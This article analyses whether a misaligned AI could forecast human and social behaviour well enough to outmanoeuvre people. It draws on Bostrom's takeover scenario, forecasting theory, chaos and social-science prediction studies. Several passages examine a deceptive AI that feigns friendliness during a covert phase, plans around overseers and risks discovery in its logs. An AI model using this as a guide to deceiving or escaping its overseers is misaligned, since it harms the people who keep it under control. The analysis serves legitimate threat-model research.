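# Can a Strategic AI Predict People and Societies Well Enough to Look Omniscient, and What Would Make Its Models Fail?

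## What it would mean for an AI to look omniscient

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Part of the field studies what would happen if that effort failed and a capable system pursued goals that people would resist. Such a system would have to take people's behaviour into account. A *strategic AI* chooses actions partly by forecasting how other agents will respond. A chess program is a strategic AI on a very small scale, since it picks its move by working through the possible replies. The systems that worry alignment researchers would forecast the responses of voters, engineers, regulators and armies.

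An engineer building a bridge has to forecast loads and weather, which don't deliberately work against her. But a plan that people might oppose works only if the planner foresees what they will do about it, or arranges things so that their response makes no difference. In 1946 the United States proposed to put nuclear technology under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the other members to outvote it there, and the proposal failed.

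### The argument in premises

The best-known version of the claim that a machine could plan around all of humanity comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. He counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Two of the six are largely about other people: strategizing, which includes overcoming opposition, and social manipulation, which includes winning support and escaping human control. In his takeover scenario, the machine makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly while it prepares, and acts openly only at the end. An argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, condenses this into the premise that an early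 superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to bring everything on Earth, including humans, under its control.

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related argument that people who hope to outwit a superintelligence tend to propose tricks that even a human adversary would anticipate. A Lawfare review of the book identifies three questions that it leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity.

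None of these writers itemises what the machine would have to get right about people. Written out, the claim needs four premises:

1. The behaviour of people and institutions is regular enough to predict.
2. An AI can infer the hidden causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs, desires and private loyalties, from evidence within its reach.
3. Its forecasts stay accurate when it acts on them.
4. The people it models cannot escape the model by hiding things, by acting at random, or by modelling the AI in return.

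If all four hold, the AI will know how people would respond to each plan before it chooses one, and people will find no gap in its predictions that they can use against it.

Weather forecasting needs only the analogues of the first two, because a storm cannot hide or change course in response to a forecast. People can do both, so success at forecasting physical systems only partly carries over to predicting people.

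Each premise can fail without the others. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, partly doubt the first because chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, and they infer that this would make people harder to manipulate. The second can fail because good prediction often requires planning and carrying out experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in a companion page, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. To learn how a minister behaves under pressure, an AI may have to put the minister under pressure, and the minister may notice. Yudkowsky and Soares's stock-market example shows how the third can fail. When a hedge fund correctly judges that a share is underpriced and buys it, the buying pushes up the price until the fund can no longer profit from that judgement.

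### Apparent omniscience

An AI could look omniscient while knowing far less than everything. *Apparent omniscience* means forecasting so much better than an observer can that the observer finds no errors to exploit. Whether an AI meets this working definition depends on the observer and on which events the observer can check.

The closest established notion is "efficiency", which Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, defines in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it picks. We shouldn't expect a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but we also shouldn't expect to know beforehand that its estimate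 will be 10% too high, because it could use any reasoning that revealed the bias to us and would correct the estimate itself.

Economists hold a similar view of prices in heavily traded markets. Crashes show that markets are sometimes wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict when the next correction will come. Someone watching an apparently omniscient AI would likewise see it make mistakes, but couldn't predict which way it would err and so couldn't exploit its errors.

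The condition is easy to put in symbols. Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, let p be the AI's forecast, and let K be everything the observer knows, p included. The AI is epistemically efficient relative to that observer when

E[Y | K] = p,

which means that the observer's own best estimate, once she has heard the forecast, is simply the forecast. If anything she knows moves her estimate away from p, she has found an error.

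That "if" is open to question when the forecasts are about people. The argument about hydrogen atoms is persuasive because no human has private evidence about the inside of a star. But a woman who decided last night to resign, and has told nobody, has private evidence about tomorrow. An AI can't infer her decision through better reasoning unless the decision has left traces. Arbital's explicit requirement is that an efficient agent must always be able to learn a model at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. For forecasts about people, this assumes much of the second premise.

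Efficiency also requires more than greater skill. You will lose most games against a somewhat stronger chess player, but you will occasionally spot a real blunder. When Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, makes a move that looks bad, you start searching for what you missed. Yudkowsky and Soares use this reaction to show how large a gap they mean. Carlsen may himself play losing moves against Stockfish, a chess program, so he is efficient relative to most people but not to Stockfish.

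Real omniscience depends only on what the knower knows. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined it as an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature, so that nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. Apparent omniscience also depends on the observer, so a forecaster can lose it without getting any worse if the observer gets better.

Being hard to out-predict is different from being powerful. Short-term share prices are about as hard to out-guess as anything in ordinary life, but a stock market cannot design a nuclear plant. Large corporations have enormous resources, yet they make errors that outsiders can identify years in advance. Arbital mentions companies whose share price rises as soon as they dismiss a chief executive. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom that a large gain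 in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power, and that the machine might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. A prisoner who could predict every word his guards will say would still be locked in, unless one of those predictions showed him how to get out.

An AI could therefore be dangerous without looking omniscient. A commenter on Arbital's page raises this objection, arguing that efficiency is sufficient for many of the interesting consequences of superintelligence but necessary for almost none. That seems right about danger, but efficiency is still the right standard for the narrower claim that people could not outmanoeuvre such a system, since outmanoeuvring it means finding an error and using it.

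### Who is watching, and what they can check

The claim that an AI looks omniscient is therefore incomplete unless we specify the observer, who might be one office worker, a ministry, an intelligence service, or all of humanity with all its instruments. Arbital uses "efficient" without qualification only for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain. A system could look omniscient to the office worker long before it came near that standard.

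Observers can also improve. The research group AI Impacts reasons that if humans, perhaps with the help of narrow AI tools, were already close to the best possible performance on many skills, a superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over them. It credits a version of this argument to Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. How close people are to that limit will vary with the kind of event being predicted. But the AI should be compared with people who have their own forecasting software, and they may find it quite fallible even if it leaves an unaided person helpless.

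An observer can check a forecast only if the question is definite and she can see the answer in time for it to be useful. She can check a forecast that answers "Will the committee approve the budget on Friday?" but mostly can't check one that answers "Will this reform weaken the courts over the next forty years?" So even if an AI reveals all its forecasts, she is judging a sample tilted towards short-run, public, clear-cut events.

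A less obvious gap is that an AI's forecasts about the options it rejects are never tested. AI Impacts notes that skill at many tasks requires predictions that depend on what one decides to do. Suppose an AI wants a director to sign a contract, and forecasts that she will sign if it writes to her and refuse if it telephones. It writes, and she signs. Nobody learns what she would have done if it had telephoned, so the forecast about the call remains untested, even though it helped the AI choose its plan. An observer could find the AI's record spotless while many of the judgements behind its plans were wrong.

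### Scoring a forecast

The simplest standard measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

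Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what goes wrong with a more naive rule that rewards a forecaster with the probability it gave to whatever actually happened. Suppose one outcome has an 80% chance. An honest forecaster earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Their page gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term; the conclusion is the same.) A forecaster that claims certainty earns 0.8, so the rule breeds overconfidence. Under the Brier score the honest forecaster averages 0.16 and the falsely certain one 0.20, and honesty wins. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

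q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows q. The second is the penalty for stating anything other than q, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Yudkowsky and Soares favour scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. Among rules that reward honesty, this is the only one that gives the same total whether several questions are scored together or separately. Its penalty for false certainty also has no limit, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1, so an AI that claimed to be certain of every answer would risk an infinite penalty on its first mistake.

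*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is desirable but fairly easy to achieve. If a judge grants half of all applications, a forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster sorts the applications into two equal piles and says 0.9 for each one in the first and 0.1 for each one in the second. If the judge grants 90% of the first pile and 10% of the second, she is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is 0.09, closer to the 0 that an omniscient forecaster would get.

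The second forecaster could also take the first one's money. If he sells tickets for 0.50 each that pay 1 when the judge grants an application, she can buy only those in her first pile and gain an average of 0.40 per ticket. His calibration doesn't protect him, because it compares his forecasts only with their own track record, and she knows something they leave out. He would look omniscient to her only if she knew nothing that could improve his forecasts.

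### Plans with many steps

A score measures forecasts one at a time, but a plan may need several of them to come true. A step is any point where the plan depends on somebody responding as forecast. If the AI predicts each response correctly with probability r, and errors at different steps are independent, then all n steps of a plan go as expected with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
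|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If forecasting errors are independent, a ten-step plan with 95% reliable forecasts has about a 60% chance of running exactly as foreseen, as does a fifty-step plan with 99% reliable forecasts. For the fifty-step plan to run exactly as foreseen nine times in ten, each forecast would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

Observers will struggle to tell these rows apart. An AI that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting twenty checked forecasts in a row correct, and its audience might well call it infallible if it did. If the same AI ran a fixed fifty-step plan, every step would go as expected about one time in thirteen.

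Independence is often a bad assumption for forecasts about people, because their errors share causes. Suppose all ten forecasts rest on the belief that a minister fears scandal above everything. They may then all be right or all be wrong together, in which case the plan succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors never coincide, each step fails in a different 5% of cases, and the plan succeeds only half the time. Ten steps at 95% can therefore give any success rate from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors are correlated. For fifty steps at 99%, the range is 50% to 99%. Although shared errors make a single plan more likely to succeed, they make backups less useful, because a second plan built on the same mistake about the minister fails along with the first.

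Later steps may also be harder to foresee than early ones. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who observes that uncertainty grows quickly as one forecasts further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. A planner who fixes all fifty steps on the first day has to forecast as far ahead as the fiftieth.

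Most competent planners instead take one step, look at what happened, and plan again, so each forecast has to reach only a short way ahead. If the AI can find another route with probability c when a response surprises it, the chance of getting past each step rises from r to r + (1 − r)c. With r at 95% and c at 80%, that chance is 99%, and a ten-step plan succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%. If r is 99% and c is still 80%, a fifty-step plan also succeeds about 90% of the time. A planner can also reduce the number of risky steps. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter replies that a capable system would make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

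Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps is therefore a poor argument that an AI's plans must fail. But an AI can replan only if a surprise leaves it able to act. A salesman who misjudges a customer can try another one. In the covert phase of Bostrom's scenario, an engineer who can switch the system off may read the logs on a day when the AI expected her not to. For steps like that, c is close to zero, and a plan with ten of them, each 95% likely to succeed, again has only a 60% chance of success.

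## How predictable people and societies are

A forecast about a person can go wrong for three reasons. The forecaster may lack data that somebody could have collected, or may have the data but a poor model of how they relate to the outcome. The third reason is *inherent uncertainty*, which means that nothing anyone could measure beforehand determines the outcome. An AI can reduce the first problem with more sensors and the second with better reasoning. Only inherent uncertainty counts against the premise that people and institutions behave regularly enough to predict.

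### Splitting up the error

In the earlier example, the judge grants half of all applications. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and sorting the applications into two piles lowers it to 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is error due to missing data. A forecaster who has the same two piles but is too cautious, and says 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, scores 0.10, with the extra 0.01 due to a poor model. If nothing else about the applications or the judge would sharpen the forecasts, the remaining 0.09 is inherent uncertainty.

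The same split works for any outcome Y if we measure error by the average squared gap. Let X be the data the forecaster has, let f(X) be her forecast, and let Z be everything that anyone could have measured at the time, X included. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | Z])²] + E[Var(Y | Z)].

The first term on the right is the error from a poor model, the gap between her forecast and the best forecast her data allow. The middle term is the error from missing data, the gap between that best forecast and the best one anyone could have made. The last term is the inherent uncertainty.

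It is hard to tell missing data from inherent uncertainty because nobody has Z. A forecaster who fails with ten thousand facts about a family might have succeeded with one more. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-part version of the formula, in which "learning error" comes from a poor model and "irreducible error" combines the other two terms. The name "irreducible error" can mislead, because the error is irreducible only for a fixed set of variables and may shrink when someone measures a new one.

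### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a few physical systems, one can calculate how soon inherent uncertainty makes prediction fail. In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially with time. On the AI Impacts blog, Jeffrey Heninger works through a simple example, a physicist's version of pinball.

Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. Imagine two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, and those directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After they cross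 the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d.

So each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by at least five. If the uncertainty starts at ε and the player can tolerate an uncertainty of T, the forecast is useful for at most

n = ln(T/ε) / ln 5

bounces. Let T be 2 cm, the radius of a disk, since with more uncertainty than that a ball aimed at the centre might miss altogether. A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre gives a horizon of 3.3 bounces. A measurement a million times finer, down to the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m), gives 11.9. The millionfold improvement has bought ln(10⁶)/ln 5 ≈ 8.6 bounces, and it would buy the same 8.6 from any starting point, because every further bounce requires five times the precision.

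Better measurement stops helping once the ball's position is known to about an atom's width. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the position more precisely than that makes the velocity less certain, so the forecast fails after about as many bounces as before. With the tenth-of-a-millimetre camera, errors between the fourth and twelfth bounces come from missing data, and later errors come from inherent uncertainty, which more thought cannot remove.

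Weather behaves similarly on a larger scale. Heninger and Johnson put the useful limit of atmospheric simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the place and season give better forecasts.

It is much less clear whether this carries over to people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. They leave open whether the brain amplifies atomic uncertainty until it affects behaviour, or whether some non-chaotic level in between stops it. Plenty of behaviour is predictable. If you ask a woman her name, she will give the same answer whatever a particular neuron was doing a second earlier. We can therefore infer little from chaos in neurons about how far ahead we can forecast a person's behaviour, and nobody has derived an equivalent of the factor of five for something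 like a cabinet meeting.

### What chaos leaves possible

Even if important parts of human life are chaotic, a superintelligence might still outmanoeuvre people. If chaos ruled that out, it would also stop people from achieving much, yet humans live with the same chaotic weather and have landed on the moon. Anyone arguing that chaos keeps people safe would also have to show that humans have already found most of the world's regularities, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress.

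Heninger himself points out that skilled pinball players mostly avoid the part of the board where the motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, so they don't have to forecast twelve bounces. A planner can do the same with people. If it cannot tell how a committee of nine strangers will vote after an open debate, it may look for a route that needs only one official whose habits it knows. But avoiding chaos rules out every plan that runs through the unpredictable region. The planner must also be able to choose its route, which a pinball player can't do once the ball is loose among the disks.

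A system's statistics can be predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, past records show how often it rains in London in March, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next March. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems but describe two kinds of system where it fails. In a non-stationary system, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. In a multistable system, the long-run pattern depends on the starting conditions. Human institutions may well have both features. Decades of data on bank withdrawals in calm years, for instance, are little help in predicting withdrawals during the week of a panic.

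Chaos limits everyone's forecasts, but the AI may still have an advantage within that limit. Someone who can see eight bounces ahead will beat a rival who can see three in any bet on the sixth bounce, and Heninger allows that a superintelligence might out-predict us at such ranges. Beyond the twelfth bounce the AI loses this advantage, but it may still look omniscient. If it gives honest probabilities for the twentieth bounce, an observer who knows no more than it does will find no error to exploit. Chaos does rule out real omniscience, and it undermines any plan that needs a particular result on the twentieth bounce.

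### Forecasting children's lives

No formula gives the prediction horizon for a human life, so researchers have to measure predictability by trying to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Between each child's birth and ninth birthday, researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, visited the children's homes and given them tests. The contest data included 12,942 variables about 4,242 families.

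Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two were the child's school grades and "grit", a self-reported measure of perseverance. The other four were the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families so that teams could train their models, and withheld the rest for scoring. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

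Salganik and colleagues scored the entries by R², which compares a team's average squared error with the error from predicting the training average for every family. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the average. The best entries reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. The square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9, so the typical error in predicting grades was 90% as large as it would be for someone who knew only the average grade.

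*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) notes that R² is a rescaled Brier score for the yes-or-no outcomes. The rescaling matters for rare outcomes such as eviction. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, so a forecaster who said 6% every time would get a Brier score of about 0.056. An R² of 0.05 lowers that to about 0.054. Both scores look very good next to the 0.25 from always saying 50%, yet the best team in the contest could barely tell which families would be evicted. An observer judging how well an AI predicts rare events should therefore compare its score with the score from always forecasting the base rate. Ranking these outcomes by R² is also risky because their base rates differ (21% for layoffs and 23% for job training).

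A simple benchmark using four variables did nearly as well as the best entries, so the thousands of other variables added little. The four were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and a measure of the outcome or something close to it at age nine.

Many teams using different methods all failed, and their forecasts resembled one another. For every outcome, the two most divergent entries were closer together than the best entry was to the truth, and the size of an error depended far more on the family than on the method. This makes it less likely that one clever technique would have succeeded, but it doesn't prove that the outcomes are inherently uncertain. All the teams learned from the same couple of thousand families, so they could have shared a poor model as well as missing data. Lundberg and colleagues show how easily this happens. Even if an expert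 cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a linear model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 training cases.

More capable AI might reduce that part of the error. The teams built their models in 2017, mostly from the contest data alone. A system that had reliable outside knowledge about how families fare would need fewer cases to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that human experts have such knowledge, and it is an open question whether a newer AI could acquire it.

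Sara McLanahan, one of the contest's organisers, offered two explanations in an announcement by Princeton's school of public and international affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Either luck plays a large part in people's lives, or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. She could not tell whether the uncertainty was inherent or came from missing data.

### What the forecasters didn't know

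Lundberg and colleagues went back to the families to look for the cause. They held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, and chose many children whose grades had turned out far above or far below the best model's prediction. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual grade, and so was less likely to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

Some of the causes arose after the last survey. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and mostly did well while working upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the one term used to measure his grades, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model predicted an average of 3.15 on a four-point scale, and he got 1.75. His mother then stopped him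 from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

In other cases the cause existed by age nine, but the survey did not capture it. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75, while the model predicted 3.04. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of the four possible answers, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, and she got 1.25.

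Hennessey's and Lola's cases suggest missing data. Bella's and Charles's seem closer to inherent uncertainty, at least when forecasting from age nine. We can't tell from the interviews how much of the total error each cause explains, because the researchers chose the families partly for being badly predicted, and because people are good at finding reasons for how their lives went. The interviewers didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts, as the details that mattered differed between homes, such as a neighbour in one and a basement in another.

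That limits the benefit of collecting more data. If researchers follow more families with the same questionnaire, their models improve but still lack the facts that the questionnaire omits. If they add questions without adding families, they capture more of those facts but have fewer cases per fact from which to learn what each one means. Adding both could help or hurt, depending on the balance between them.

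An AI with access to people's messages and devices could revise its forecasts as events happened, whereas the contest teams had to guess from a nine-year-old's file what would happen at fifteen. It could notice in the first week of term, for example, that Charles had moved downstairs. Lundberg and colleagues name very short horizons as a likely exception to their pessimism, along with outcomes that closely track their own past values. Constant observation can therefore remove some of the uncertainty that seemed inherent, but only as events happen, which is of little use to a planner that must commit itself years ahead.

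### Groups and individuals

A group's average lifespan is easier to predict than how long any one member will live. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) finds that within a single birth cohort, sociodemographic characteristics explain less than 2% of the variation in lifespan, even though averages differ a good deal between groups.

A difference between groups can be large and still be little help in predicting individual outcomes. Suppose lifespans have a standard deviation of 15 years and a population divides into two equal halves, one of which lives 4.2 years longer on average. That is a large social inequality, yet each half's average is only 2.1 years from the overall mean, so group membership explains (2.1/15)², or 2%, of the variance in lifespan. A pension fund with a million members can base its business on that difference, but it is almost no help in predicting when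 a particular rival will die.

This study measures the combined effect of missing data and inherent uncertainty, because it tests only how well a set of social characteristics predicts outcomes. A doctor with a scan would predict some patients' outcomes more accurately.

Language models offer another way to fill in missing data, because they can use what people write as well as their multiple-choice answers. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used texts that British children born in 1958 had written at age 11 to predict their cognitive ability and how far they went in education. The predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data and teachers' assessments. The result held when the analysis included only 1,618 people with complete records, though performance varied more.

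A child's writing evidently contains information that a questionnaire would miss, and it is cheap to collect. However, a model's advantage over a teacher depends partly on how well the teacher predicts, and it doesn't show how close either is to the best possible forecast. The same kind of text also might not work for children today, whose routes through education differ from those of people who left school in the 1970s.

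### A ceiling for everyday movement

Much of what people do over short periods is routine. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) made the best-known measurement of this in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*. They used three months of phone records from 50,000 people, which showed the mast nearest to each person when they used their phone. From these records, they estimated how often an ideal forecaster who knew a person's earlier locations could name their location in the next hour.

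They based their answer on *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 64 equally likely places has six. People visit some places far more than others and follow a fairly regular order. Once Song and colleagues accounted for these patterns, the typical person's entropy was about 0.8 bits, less than that of a coin toss.

A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a forecaster names the right place with probability Π out of N possible places. To report where the person really was, you could first say whether the forecast was right. That takes an average of H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) bits. If it was wrong, you would have to say which of the other N − 1 places was the right one, and that takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The whole report has to cover the person's entropy S, so

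S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

For any forecaster who beats random guessing, the right-hand side falls as Π rises, so a given S sets a maximum Π. With 64 places and an entropy of 0.8 bits, the two sides are equal when Π is about 93%, the figure Song and colleagues reported as typical.

The 93% is an upper limit on forecast accuracy, not an accuracy that anyone achieved. Guessing the place where a person is usually found at a given hour was right about 70% of the time. The limit applies only to forecasts based on past locations alone, so the remaining 7% mixes inherent uncertainty with missing data. An AI that could also read a person's calendar might do better than 93%.

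Much of the predictive success also comes from routine hours, when people are asleep at home or sitting at their desks. Missing seven per cent of a week means missing nearly twelve hours, and if an official meets a journalist, she will probably do it during those twelve hours.

### Crowds that copy one another

A planner often cares about a total, such as a vote share or a sales figure, and totals can be far easier to forecast than individual choices. Suppose an AI can predict how each of a million people will vote no better than a coin toss. If they decide independently, a candidate's final share will still have a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points, because the individual errors mostly cancel out.

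They cancel much less when people copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, known as the Music Lab experiment. They built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors chose without knowing what other people had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

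All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but they produced different hits. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. One song that ranked 26th of 48 among those visitors came first in one world and 40th in another. Social influence also widened the gap between hits and flops. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and less predictable.

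Of all these studies, Music Lab comes closest to isolating inherent uncertainty. A poor model of musical taste cannot explain why the same song succeeded in one world and failed in another, and neither can missing data about the song. The worlds differed only in who happened to arrive when and what they picked, and the download counts then magnified those accidents. (A published forecast can feed back into people's choices in a similar way.)

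The winning song was hardest to predict before anyone had made a choice. Once a few hundred people had chosen, a forecaster could see which songs were ahead and knew that the lead would attract more downloads. An AI that had to name the winner on the first day would often have been wrong, however well it understood music. Its task would have been much easier if it could wait for the early counts or prepare for several possible winners.

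## Working out what another person believes and wants

The hits in the Music Lab depended on accidents that nobody could have foreseen, but a person's next action often depends on beliefs and desires she already has. Others have to infer these from what they can observe. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour.

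### The false-belief test

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested children's theory of mind with short stories about mistaken beliefs. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Very young children tend to say the box, because that is where the marble is. From the age of about four, most say the basket, which suggests that they can distinguish Sally's belief from the truth.

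But a child could reach the same answer without thinking about beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass. The rule fails if Anne texts Sally that she has moved the marble, because Sally will now go to the box, though she last saw the marble in the basket. We could keep adding exceptions, first for text messages and then for messages from someone Sally distrusts, but someone who understands that Sally acts on what she believes needs none of them.

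### From actions back to beliefs

The story tells us how Sally came by her belief. Usually a forecaster sees only what a person does and has to reason backwards. Planning goes from beliefs and desires to an action, so researchers call the reverse *inverse planning*: given the action, which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible? Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes Bayesian methods as the mainstream way to handle the uncertainty. The forecaster gives each combination of a belief b and a desire d a probability, and on seeing an action a applies Bayes' rule:

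P(b, d | a) = P(a | b, d) × P(b, d) / P(a).

The term P(a | b, d), the forecaster's model of planning, is the probability that someone with belief b and desire d would take action a.

Suppose Maria's office kitchen always has tea but sometimes runs out of coffee. A café across the road sells both. She is equally likely to want either drink, and there is a 20% chance she thinks the coffee has run out. She goes to the nearest place she thinks has what she wants, except that one time in ten she goes to the other place on a whim. We see her cross the road to the café.

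| Maria wants | She thinks the kitchen | Probability before | Chance that she would go to the café | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | has coffee | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| Coffee | has run out | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Tea | has coffee | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| Tea | has run out | 10% | 10% | 6% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products over all four rows, which is 0.18. Seeing Maria's short walk raises the chance that she thinks the coffee has run out from 20% to 56%, and the chance that she wants coffee from 50% to 72%.

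The forecaster can now compare ways of influencing her. Suppose he wants to keep her in the building for her next drink, and that her belief and taste won't change unless he intervenes. If he does nothing, the probability that she goes out is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. If he tells her that there is coffee in the kitchen and she believes him, it falls to 10%. If he refills the jar without telling her, it stays at 50%, because she acts on what she thinks is in the jar.

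The method can fail if the list of explanations leaves out the true one. If Maria crossed the road to meet a journalist, none of the four rows is right, but their probabilities still add up to 100%. The method can also fail if its model of how she plans is wrong. If she chose between the kitchen and the café by tossing a coin, her walk would reveal nothing about what she believed or wanted, because it would be equally likely under every row.

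Psychologists disagree about where people get their model of planning. According to "theory-theory", children build theories of how minds work and test them much as a scientist would. According to "simulation theory", people ask what they themselves would do if they had the other person's beliefs and desires. Simulation works only if the two minds are alike, which is a safer assumption when a person predicts another person than when a machine does. Cuzzolin nevertheless recommends that a machine with no evidence about someone start from its own reasoning and correct its model of that person as evidence arrives.

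### Association, cause and plan

Moore and colleagues distinguish several abilities that are often all called theory of mind. *Associative theory of mind* connects cues about a person's mental state with the behaviour that usually follows them. *Causal theory of mind* treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. *Planning theory of mind* uses a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to plan actions that change what that person thinks or does.

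An associative forecaster that had watched Maria's office for a year could predict her movements well, partly because it would have learned that she rarely leaves when the kitchen has coffee. If somebody asked it how to keep her in the building, it might recommend refilling the coffee jar. But Maria stayed in when the jar was full because she usually knew it was full. The forecast fails if someone refills the jar secretly, because she doesn't know the coffee is there.

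The false-belief test can't show which of these abilities a person used, because the person only watches and predicts one familiar kind of action, and any of the abilities is enough for that.

### What language models' test scores show

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic theory-of-mind tests, though nobody had trained them to. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this opened the debate over whether language models have a theory of mind. To rule out memorised answers, Kosinski used forty new false-belief tasks written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. Tomer Ullman then showed that trivial changes to these kinds of tasks, such as making a bag transparent, could make the models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the models, which had never seen a transparent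 bag, made many of these errors because they understood the physical world poorly, not because they couldn't represent beliefs. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests, including irony, indirect requests and faux pas, and found that LLaMA2 beat people only on the faux pas test.

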